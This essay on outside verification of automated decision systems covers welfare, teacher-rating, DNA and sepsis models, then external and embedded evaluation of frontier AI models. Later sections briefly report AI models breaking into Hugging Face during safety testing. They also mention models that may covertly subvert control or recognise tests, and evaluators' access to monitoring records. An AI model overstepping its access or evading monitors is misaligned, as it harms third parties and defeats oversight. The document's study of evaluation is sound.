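Some outsiders open an account and start testing. Some tests, such as trying to make the model misbehave, can break the provider's terms of service, and the tester risks losing the account or being sued. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and others proposed a safe harbour, a promise by companies not to punish research done in good faith. Its legal part rules out lawsuits, and its technical part protects researchers' accounts.

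Brundage and colleagues support targeted safe harbours, provided that testers follow established good practice and nobody escapes liability for real harm. If the provider decides what counts as good faith, a tester with an embarrassing result has little protection, so somebody else, such as a university or a regulator, should decide.

A safe harbour gives a tester no new access to the model. She has black-box access to the current service, which is enough for repeating and for many kinds of re-testing. Because the provider does not know that she is testing, it cannot give her special treatment, as it might an invited auditor. An invited auditor could check for such treatment by sending some of her questions through the bank's ordinary account and comparing the answers.

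### What open weights leave hidden

If the bank used a model with published weights, most of the negotiation would be unnecessary. The auditor could download the same version, keep it for as long as the dispute lasted, and run any test she liked without the developer's knowledge. Other auditors could repeat her work. The hardware is affordable for small models but expensive for large ones. The Qwen model with 235 billion weights, which gave 80 different answers about Feynman, takes 470 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so it needs at least six chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

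Published weights do not show which instructions the bank gave the model, which passages of the bank's policy the software retrieved, or where the bank set its cutoffs. They also do not include the training data. Unless the developer publishes that separately, an auditor who suspects that the model learned a prejudice from old loan files has to infer it from the model's behaviour. The serving software matters too, as the missing marker in the test of Kimi K2 showed. If the bank trains the open model further on its own customers' files, the new model's weights are closed as well, and with better reason, because they may contain those customers' data.

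Publishing a model's weights also makes misuse easier, and the developer cannot undo it. The danger is slight for a small model that scores loans but serious for one that can break into computer networks. Open weights are therefore a realistic option for the bank's model but a poor general rule for the most capable models. A bank that does not need the strongest model available could choose an open one for this reason.

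### Who chooses, who pays and who publishes

| Route | Who chooses the outsider | Who pays | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's research interface | The developer | The user, unless the developer offers free use | The user, within the developer's terms |
| Remote tools for open models | The host | The host, often with public money | The researcher |
| Secure room or enclave | Both sides, by agreement | Open to negotiation | The auditor, for results that both sides allow out |
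| Framework of Hurel and colleagues | The developer, after vetting | Not settled | Depends on the contract; the developer hears of dangerous findings first |
| Audits of Brundage and colleagues | The company, with rules against shopping for a lenient auditor | Not settled; they want alternatives to payment by the company | Auditor and company, in summarised or redacted form |
| Article 92 | The Commission; the provider may object | Presumably the Commission, for which the experts work | The Commission; its experts are bound by confidentiality |
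| Article 40 | A national regulator | The researcher's own funders | The researcher, who has to publish free of charge |
| Safe harbour | The testers themselves, if they meet the conditions | The tester | The tester, usually after warning the developer |
| Open weights | Nobody | The tester | Anyone |

The routes that give deeper access mostly let the company influence at least two of these matters. An auditor who hopes for another contract next year has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. A regulator could go further by collecting a fee from every company and assigning the auditors. This would cost the industry no more than paying auditors directly, but a regulator without enough expertise might assign the wrong ones.

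Secrecy about the results limits reproducibility. If the auditor may publish only a summary, Lind and everyone else must trust her much as they would otherwise have to trust the bank. This is an improvement, because she has no stake in the loan, but Felten's standard requires that members of the public be able to check the decision themselves, and they still cannot. Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be reproducible wherever feasible. A regulator could apply this idea by giving a second auditor, whom the company has not met, the same access and the same cases, and publishing whether the two agree.

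## What happened when outsiders re-checked public and medical systems

Outsiders whom no regulator had appointed made the best-documented attempts to check automated decision systems. A teachers' union went to court, journalists filed public records requests, defence lawyers asked a judge for a program's code, and hospital researchers compared a model's alerts with what happened to the patients. They got very different kinds of access, which largely determined what they could find.

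### Houston's teachers

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a statistical model licensed from the software company SAS. EVAAS compares how much a teacher's pupils improved in standardised tests with the average improvement across the state, then divides the difference by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, to produce an index. The district's board treated teachers with an index below −2 as ineffective. Pupils' results counted for half of a teacher's appraisal in most of these years, and the district aimed to retain no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

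The union and nine teachers sued. In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (Smith, 2017), a federal magistrate judge found that the teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. SAS kept its code secret even from the district, which neither verified the scores nor hired anyone to do so. The district conceded that teachers could not replicate their scores from the information they had. The teachers' expert could not replicate them either, despite having much more access to the code than any teacher.

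Each teacher's score depends on all the others, so access to one teacher's file would not have been enough to re-check her score. Suppose three classes improve by 4, 6 and 8 points. The average is 6, so the first teacher is 2 points below it. If a clerk then corrects the third class's improvement to 2 points, the average falls to 4 and the first teacher is exactly average, although nothing in her own file has changed. The district told teachers that it could not recalculate one score on its own. It would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everybody's results.

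The judge relied on *James Banks and Harold E. Faulkner, Petitioners, v. Federal Aviation Administration* (Williams, 1982), a federal appeals court case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine samples. When their lawyer asked for the samples, the laboratory had already thrown them away. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) argued that the controllers could question the laboratory's director instead. The court excluded the results, holding that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, entitled the controllers to test the samples themselves because there was no other real evidence against them.

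The FAA also argued that it had no duty to keep samples held by a private laboratory. Williams rejected this, because samples can be stored for years at little cost and an agency that plans to rely on them must make sure someone preserves them. A welfare office whose supplier deletes an old model could face the same objection.

The controllers wanted a second decision, which another laboratory can make with only the sample. The teachers wanted to recalculate their scores by SAS's own method, which is a re-run and requires SAS's code and everybody's data. Judge Smith nevertheless thought the teachers' argument was stronger than the controllers' in one respect, because scientists agree on how to detect a drug but not on how to measure good teaching.

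The judge defined an accurate score narrowly, as one that SAS had calculated correctly by its own method, from the right data, with working software. He treated whether the score measured good teaching as a separate question, on which the law required only that the policy be a rational way to pursue a legitimate aim. One of the teachers' experts had agreed that the scores were correlated with effectiveness, if effectiveness means raising test results. The judge dismissed the teachers' challenge on this point, along with their claims that the system was vague and treated them unequally. The ruling seems to allow a government to use an imprecise measure, provided that the people it dismisses can check their scores.

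The district also argued that the Constitution does not require replication "down to the last decimal point". The judge answered that an error of a hundredth of a point could move a teacher into a different category. The district then argued that the teachers could not force SAS to give up its trade secrets. The judge agreed, but held that the secrets did not entitle the district to violate its employees' rights, and that the proper remedy was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

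That remedy remained hypothetical because the claim never reached trial. The judge denied the district's request for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on the due process claim, which let the claim proceed. Loewus (2017), in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*, reports that the district settled in October, paid $237,000 in legal fees and agreed to stop dismissing teachers over "unverifiable" scores. It had ended its contract with SAS the year before. According to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*, the ban applies for as long as a teacher cannot independently test or challenge the score, so the district could resume such dismissals if a vendor opened its calculations. The case ended without anyone successfully re-running a score, so it did not show whether SAS had made a mistake about any teacher.

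### Rotterdam's model in reporters' hands

Journalists got further with a welfare model, although it took them nearly two years. Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, made more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam handed over its model. The city had used the model from 2017 to 2021 to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules, and investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. Some investigations involved home visits in which officials reportedly counted toothbrushes.

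Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each variable instead. The web file that drew the charts turned out to contain the actual rows of training data, without names or postcodes. Most municipalities disclose much less, as Feathers (2023) points out in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*.

The model took in 315 facts about each person and passed them through 500 decision trees. Each tree asks up to nine questions, such as whether the person is female, and corrects for the mistakes of the trees before it. It would be hopeless to look for an explanation by reading 500 trees, but Lighthouse Reports could run the file. The reporters first checked whether the model flagged two groups equally often:

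P(flagged | woman) = P(flagged | man)

This can fail because the women in the data happen to be younger, say. They therefore made two copies of the data, set everyone to female in one and to male in the other, left the other facts alone, and scored both. If sex itself made no difference, then for any set of other facts c,

P(flagged | woman, c) = P(flagged | man, c)

In this second test, the model was 1.25 times as likely to flag women as men, and about 2.2 times as likely to flag people with poor Dutch as people with good Dutch. In the real data, parents appeared in the high-risk group almost 1.7 times as often as their share of the data would predict. When the reporters changed everyone's record to show one child and left everything else the same, the factor was only 1.09, so most of the gap came from other characteristics that tend to go with being a parent.

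The reporters changed one fact at a time in a preserved model to see how its output changed, as Han did with case 2270. They did not re-run anyone's past decision. This method cannot show that the model's response is mistaken, because an accurate model will give higher scores to a group that does break the rules more often. To check whether one did, Lighthouse Reports needed the outcomes of past investigations, which the city withheld. The reporters also had only the training data, in which about half the people had broken a rule, compared with 21 per cent in a random sample of recipients. They repeated the tests on artificial data and got mostly similar results.

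Outsiders could find some of the worst faults without running an experiment. The training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880, yet age influenced the score more than any other factor. The city's own evaluation found the model only 50 per cent better than choosing people at random. If 21 of every 100 people chosen at random had broken a rule, about 32 of every 100 people flagged would have done so, and the other 68 would have been investigated despite breaking no rule. The code also contained a script to test for bias, which the city confirmed it had not used.

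Rotterdam had already paused the model in 2021, so the investigation was not what stopped it. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, government-backed auditors had by then criticised the risk of bias and found that citizens could not tell whether the model had flagged them. The city accepted the reporters' overall findings, said its own tests had reached similar conclusions, and dropped the language variables. It would not share details of the next model it was building. The city had also retrained the old model every year, and the reporters had only the version from 2020 and 2021, so someone flagged in 2018 still cannot find out how that year's model assessed them.

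### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam was much more forthcoming about the model it was developing to select welfare applications for investigation. In 2025, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* described what the city had tried. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, which did not explicitly include sex or ethnic background. Its designers chose a type of model that people can read, unlike Rotterdam's model of 500 decision trees. It sent applications that scored above 0.56 to an investigator.

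The city supplied its code and documents at once, but privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' files. The reporters therefore designed tests, which the city ran on its own machines, returning only totals. This is structured access to data, and it depends on trust, since the city could have invented the numbers. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that it had, and the totals largely agreed with internal reports. For the first version of the model they included these percentages:

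| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6 | 53.0 |
| Applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 13.7 | 17.7 |
| Applicants with nothing to investigate whom it flagged | 25.9 | 43.9 |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6 | 33.3 |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse than Dutch applicants on the first three measures, but better on the last, because flags against Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. A model generally cannot equalise all these measures when groups differ in how often their applications merit investigation. Amsterdam chose to equalise the second, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

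In an early trial, the model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. The city gave some training examples more weight and others less, and the gap nearly disappeared in a new test. The city then used the model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men. Investigations mostly increased, while the chance that one would find something hardly changed. The city shelved the project in November.

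Lighthouse Reports thinks the cutoff was probably too low. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, whereas the city's staff used to flag only about 7 per cent. A low cutoff would explain why the model flagged too many people, but not why the bias reversed. Nobody has explained the reversal, which surprised the city even though its model was readable.

Amsterdam could not fully reproduce its own work either. When it re-ran parts of the analysis for the reporters, it could not recreate how it had split its data into training and test cases. Such splits are usually random, so the city may have been missing only the random seed. Its new figures for the reweighted model also differed from its published bias report by more than rounding could explain, though they supported the same conclusion.

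### A hidden step in New York's DNA software

Several people may have handled a gun, leaving a mixture of DNA that no analyst can untangle by eye. New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed a program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), to judge whether a suspect's DNA was part of such a mixture. The program calculates a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(E | suspect contributed) / P(E | suspect did not contribute)

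E is the DNA evidence. A ratio above 1 points towards the suspect, and a ratio below 1 points away. FST calculates a ratio at each of 15 places in the genome, called loci, and multiplies the ratios together. Suppose three loci give 10, 20 and 0.02. The product is 4, which the laboratory would call "limited" support for the prosecution. Without the third locus, it would be 200, or "strong" support.

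The laboratory used FST in about 1,350 criminal cases between 2011 and 2017 and successfully opposed defence lawyers' requests for the source code, according to ProPublica. Valerie Caproni was the first judge to order the laboratory to hand over the code, in U.S. v. Johnson, but she added a protective order that barred the parties from sharing what they read. ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code* dates the decision to July 2016.

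A defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, then found a function that dropped loci from the calculation. Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues explain in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* that the program added up, at each locus, how common the observed DNA variants were in each of four reference populations. If the total reached 97 per cent in any of them, the program ignored the locus without reporting that it had done so, whether the evidence there helped the prosecution or the defence. The laboratory seems to have added the function as a workaround in 2011, when it took the new program offline for repairs. It did not tell the state commission that had approved FST, and an official later swore that the change had not affected the method.

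ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* reports that Caproni lifted her order in 2017 at ProPublica's request. ProPublica then published the code, which allowed Matthews and colleagues to run the program with the function on and off. They tested it on the 439 mixtures from the laboratory's own validation study, whose true contributors were known. The function dropped data from 104 of the mixtures, or 24 per cent.

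The effect on the verdicts was smaller. The verbal label changed in 36 of 1,245 comparisons with people who had contributed DNA, and three true contributors became wrongly excluded. The researchers also compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed. The label changed in 115 of these 28,000 comparisons. Five of the changes falsely implicated a non-contributor, and about as many corrected a false match to an exclusion.

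Matthews and colleagues conclude that the function skewed results against innocent people. That is true of the raw ratios, but in their table of labels more changes were towards exclusion (roughly 70) than towards inclusion (roughly 40). Most innocent people probably had ratios so far below 1 that even a skewed ratio was still labelled very strong support for the defence. As with Han's refreshed credit model, the undisclosed change mattered most to people whose cases were close. Of the 294 comparisons in which either version gave a ratio between 0.001 and 1,000, 39 per cent changed label.

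Other checks would have had trouble finding this fault. A re-run would have dropped the same loci and produced the same result. Re-testing has no firm standard, because there is no agreed correct likelihood ratio even for a mixture whose contributors are known. A rival program would have given a different ratio, but this would have raised little suspicion because such programs make different assumptions. Someone who wrote a new program from the laboratory's published method might have noticed a mismatch. Reading the code was quicker, and it was possible because people had written FST line by line.

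New York's laboratory is a public body, but private vendors of similar programs claim trade secrecy, and in many cases they have persuaded courts to deny the defence access even under a protective order. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) describes a dispute over one such program, TrueAllele, in which reviewers were at first allowed only pen and paper and later won a copy they could run. Someone reading the code with a notepad might have spotted FST's hidden function, but could not have found that it affected 104 mixtures without running the program. Matthews and colleagues want public buyers to secure access when they purchase software, by favouring open code and refusing contracts that stop outsiders from testing a program or publishing the results.

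### Epic's sepsis alerts

Hospital researchers had an easier start because they already had a model's scores and their own patients' records. More than half of American hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems, which also sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic built the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems.

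In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the Epic Sepsis Model's scores with the outcomes of 38,455 stays in their hospital. The AUC was 0.63 (a coin toss would score 0.5), while Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83 in its documents. The model missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021).

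In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to matter to patients. The first version of the model also used antibiotics as an input, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection and had begun to treat it. Such a model can appear to predict sepsis well without telling the doctor anything new.

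Studies of the Epic sepsis model at other sites found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more complicated patients. An outsider who re-tested it in only one hospital could easily have concluded that it worked well while it was failing in another.

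Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed several of these criticisms. Each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time outsiders broadly confirmed its claim.

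A good AUC still leaves many false alarms. At Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 patients in the analysis had sepsis. With a cutoff that catches 60 per cent of them, the model finds 25 but also flags 163 of the 959 patients without sepsis (17 per cent), so only about 13 per cent of the patients it flags have sepsis. Catching 60 per cent required a cutoff score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Georgia, so a hospital that used another's cutoff could miss many more cases. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the scores at that point. They made up 30 per cent of Michigan's sepsis cases.

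Doctors in that study could see the alerts, which may have prompted some of them to order the cultures and antibiotics that count towards a diagnosis of sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this by running the second version silently at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in and around Boston. They then scored the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis:

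| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

When the researchers counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, an early sign that the doctor suspected sepsis, the figure for Sepsis-3 fell to 0.75. A vendor could honestly quote any of these figures, so anyone reporting a re-test has to state the definition of sepsis and the timing of the predictions as carefully as they would state the model version for a re-run.

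According to Wong and colleagues, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results.

### How each fault came to light

| System | What outsiders could use | What they found | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston's teacher scores | Part of the code | Scores that nobody outside SAS could verify | A failed attempt at a re-run |
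| Rotterdam's welfare model | Model, code and, by accident, training data | Higher scores for women and people with poor Dutch; hardly any young people in the training data | Running the model on altered files; reading the data |
| Amsterdam's welfare model | Code, and totals from tests that the city ran | Bias that reversed in live use | Re-testing on new applications |
| New York's DNA software | All the code, eventually | An undisclosed step that dropped evidence | Reading the code |
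| Epic's first sepsis model | Scores and patient records | Most sepsis cases missed | Re-testing on new patients |

Re-running past decisions did not expose any wrong ones. It might have in Houston, where the obstacle was access, but in New York it would have made the hidden function look sound. Having a working copy of the system proved more useful. The Rotterdam reporters and the New York researchers both used one for experiments, changing an input or switching off a step to see what happened. They could do this only because someone had kept the version in question.

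Re-testing on new cases found the failures that affected the most people, but it required a record of what had really happened. Hospitals have this record, but Rotterdam refused to share its own. Re-testing was also poor at finding causes. The Michigan researchers could not explain the gap until they knew how Epic defined sepsis, and Amsterdam's tests revealed a reversal that remains unexplained.

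Nobody in these cases needed mechanistic understanding, but several people needed more than inputs and outputs. They used the list of variables, the training data or the program's code to find faults that outputs alone would have hidden or left unexplained. All five systems are also simple compared with a language model. If a bank's software dropped a favourable document from Marta Lind's file before the model read it, an expert could find that step in the code, as Adams did, but there would be no function to read if the model itself had learned to disregard such documents. These cases also include only faults that outsiders managed to find, so they may not tell us much about the faults that such methods miss.

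The people these systems had judged mostly learned about the system but not about their own case. New York's defendants came closest to having their cases re-run. When the code came out, defence lawyer Christopher Flood said that everybody who had been the subject of an FST report could now find out how inaccurate it was. To find out, a defendant would need the laboratory's data from the original case and an expert who could install the program and run it with the hidden function switched off.

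## What happened when outsiders tested frontier companies' models

The New York researchers could test the city's DNA software because a judge had released the code. Outsiders who test the most capable AI models mostly have only the access the developer gives them, for as long as the developer allows. They do re-testing, in which an outside group checks some part of a company's claim that its model is safe enough to release. The results affect people like Marta Lind only indirectly, through a bank that chose its model partly because of those results.

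### Days with a borrowed model

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, says few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely. METR and Apollo Research look for dangerous abilities and for signs that a model works against its developer. The nonprofit laboratory Transluce studies behaviour such as deception and manipulation, and the company Goodfire analyses models' internal activity. The UK AI Security Institute tests models for the British government.

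OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that external assessments are meant to confirm its safety claims or add evidence to them. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), the company named the British and American government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as testers. Assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints (versions saved during development) and the final launch candidates.

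Some outside reviewers do not run the model. Stan Ventures, a marketing firm that summarized OpenAI's account, describes specialists who review the design of the company's experiments instead of reproducing them. OpenAI used these reviewers for research on how harmful someone could make an open model by retraining it. Such a review can find flaws in an experiment's design but would probably miss mistakes in carrying it out.

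Testers who do get the model may not have it for long. Some told Axios in July 2026 that they now had days before a release where they used to have weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Several groups often had to share one connection to the model, with a cap on requests. Suppose five groups share 10,000 requests a day equally, and the model does something dangerous once in 10,000 requests on average. A group with four days can send 8,000 requests, which gives it a 55 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. With three weeks, the chance would be about 98 per cent.

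*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK institute, mentions that testers could gain time by doing most of their work on a "proxy", a model that is available earlier and resembles the one the company will release. The institute admitted that nobody had settled how similar the two must be. Han's refreshed credit model decided some cases differently from its near-identical predecessor, so results from even a close proxy may not hold for the released model.

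More time with the final version would not solve everything either. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their safety. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that no test of a finished model could have caught this, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model that employees use. An outsider who only sends questions to the model cannot examine those procedures. (Models that recognise a test are a further difficulty.)

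### What the companies did with the findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (18 November 2026) examines whether companies act on what outsiders find. Stephen Casper and three colleagues at Harvard collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could be a credible hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks.

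They then looked for responses to the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. A response counted only if the company had publicly described a specific and proportionate step, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and had explicitly linked it to the finding. They found such responses to 25 findings and none to the other 154 (86 per cent). Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but took binding action in only one case.

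A company that fixed a fault quietly, or credited its own staff, would count as not responding, so these counts do not show that companies ignored 154 warnings. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, they would have acted on 102 of the 179 findings (57 per cent), but the study would still have found a response to only 14 per cent. Companies may also have good reasons to stay silent, since a detailed account of a repair can help an attacker find the original weakness.

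When a company doesn't disclose a fix, outsiders can't check whether it worked. A tester would need to run the same test on the model before and after the change, so she has to know that the change took place and still have access to the old version. The researchers compare this with food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, where established bodies oversee companies. They recommend formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up.

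### The promises of September

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company for a time, with access to its staff and internal systems, much like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. Embedding evaluators became a public commitment on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow the race towards superintelligence. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic would let evaluators examine its safety practices permanently. On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

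Six days later more than 100 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, which is an association of twelve evaluation organisations. The letter welcomed the companies' promises and set five conditions for keeping them, covering independence, a range of views, publication, protection from retaliation, and access. The signatories wanted evaluators to have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, with exceptions for customers' data.

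OpenAI set out its own terms for safety assessors on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company named four areas for assessment and seven principles. One principle gives OpenAI time to fix what assessors find before they publish. Security researchers commonly give software companies such a delay because a working attack is more dangerous once it is public, but the delay becomes a problem if nobody limits its length.

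*Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, a prospective evaluator, suggests organising evaluations around the developer's claims. The developer would state why it thinks a model is safe, evaluators would try to verify or refute each claim, and the public would see a report. This would suit reproduction well, because a second group could test the same claims.

Other commentators doubted that access would be enough. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asked how to ensure that evaluators' results would be useful. Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. A company that gives an evaluator access can still decide which of its claims she examines.

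### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms, and two of the assessors published their own accounts.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it may use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records |
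| Goodfire | Problems that arise while OpenAI trains a model | The model's internal activity |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts | Checkpoints, samples of the model's attempts, monitoring records |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults are any good | A handful of models, their unedited reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |

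Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine four claims: that training did not give models a reason to subvert control, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that it has not happened while employees used the models, and that the models' reasoning would reveal it. One genuine attempt would refute the third claim, but failing to find one proves little unless the evaluators see most of the records. If three of the employees' sessions each contained an attempt and Apollo could read a random tenth of all the sessions, it would have a 73 per cent chance of missing all three.

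Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unflattering. The evaluators can publish what an employee tells them, such as that a monitor was switched off for a week, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, they may tell readers about the refusal and how it limits their conclusions.

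Transluce's arrangement is shorter. As it explains in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have six weeks from early December. They can ask for more access as they go, and OpenAI will decide. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Set against the open letter, its terms look like this:

| What the signatories asked for | What Transluce has |
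|---|---|
| Independence and full editorial control | Control of its report, and no payment; OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve the staff |
| Several evaluators, free to report disagreements | Three other assessors, with different assignments |
| Publication, with temporary redactions to protect a few listed interests | OpenAI may request redaction of any non-public information; no published results on internal-only models |
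| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | A right to take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Access equal to that of senior employees | Access that Transluce itself calls "not comparable" to an employee's |

The rule on redactions is broader than it looks, because most of what an embedded evaluator learns is non-public by definition. The ban on results from internal-only models is more serious. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and the public will learn nothing about it from the report, although the Hugging Face breach showed that a model can do damage before its release. The board's committee will get the complete version and can act on the findings, but neither another evaluator nor the public can check whether its decisions are justified.

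### Why OpenAI set limits

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) collected the main objections. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must tell OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Von Arx argued that employees tell outsiders what the outsiders are missing. Evaluators who must choose in advance whom to interview are likely to choose people who know about the problems they already suspect.

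OpenAI told NPR that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to key safety claims. Assessors may also ask to speak to employees who are not on the list.

These reasons have some merit. An evaluator with an employee's access could leak the same secrets an employee could, and Brundage and colleagues accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential. But the claim about standards is only partly right. The AI Evaluator Forum had already published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations, and Transluce will use it to describe the terms of its work. OpenAI could fairly say that AEF-1 leaves questions open because it was not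 written specifically for embedded staff, but the company did have a standard to start from.

Confidentiality concerns also do not explain why the assignments are so narrow, because OpenAI could show evaluators more of a training run under the same confidentiality rules. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had complained that OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

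Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot, which no law required, and praised the choice of assessors. But he argued that it did not fulfil Altman's promise, and noted that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling an accord with the White House instead. His assessment seems fair, since the pilot is deeper than most earlier testing but much shallower than what Altman offered in September.

Employees' willingness to talk may matter as much as the rules. After OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni from its safety staff, they wrote to the company's oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They feared their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly and to work with outside groups as before. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. The letter gives only their side, but if they are right, even an evaluator with a long list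 of approved employees might hear little from those employees.

### Who pays the evaluators

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the evaluators are too close to the industry. He finds that several of the forum's member organisations share charitable donors and that people have moved between these organisations and AI companies. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

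Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the employment check in AEF-1, the forum's own standard, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator could therefore assess a company that was about to hire her. The standard requires evaluators to disclose whether a competitor owns a stake in them, but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. It also does not address the company's power to decide which evaluators to invite back.

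Transluce's case shows how that power might work. Transluce plans to assess OpenAI more fully in early 2027, but the two have not settled the details, so it could lose that second assignment if its first report is harsh. Goodfire's position is awkward in another way. OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's findings are meant mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

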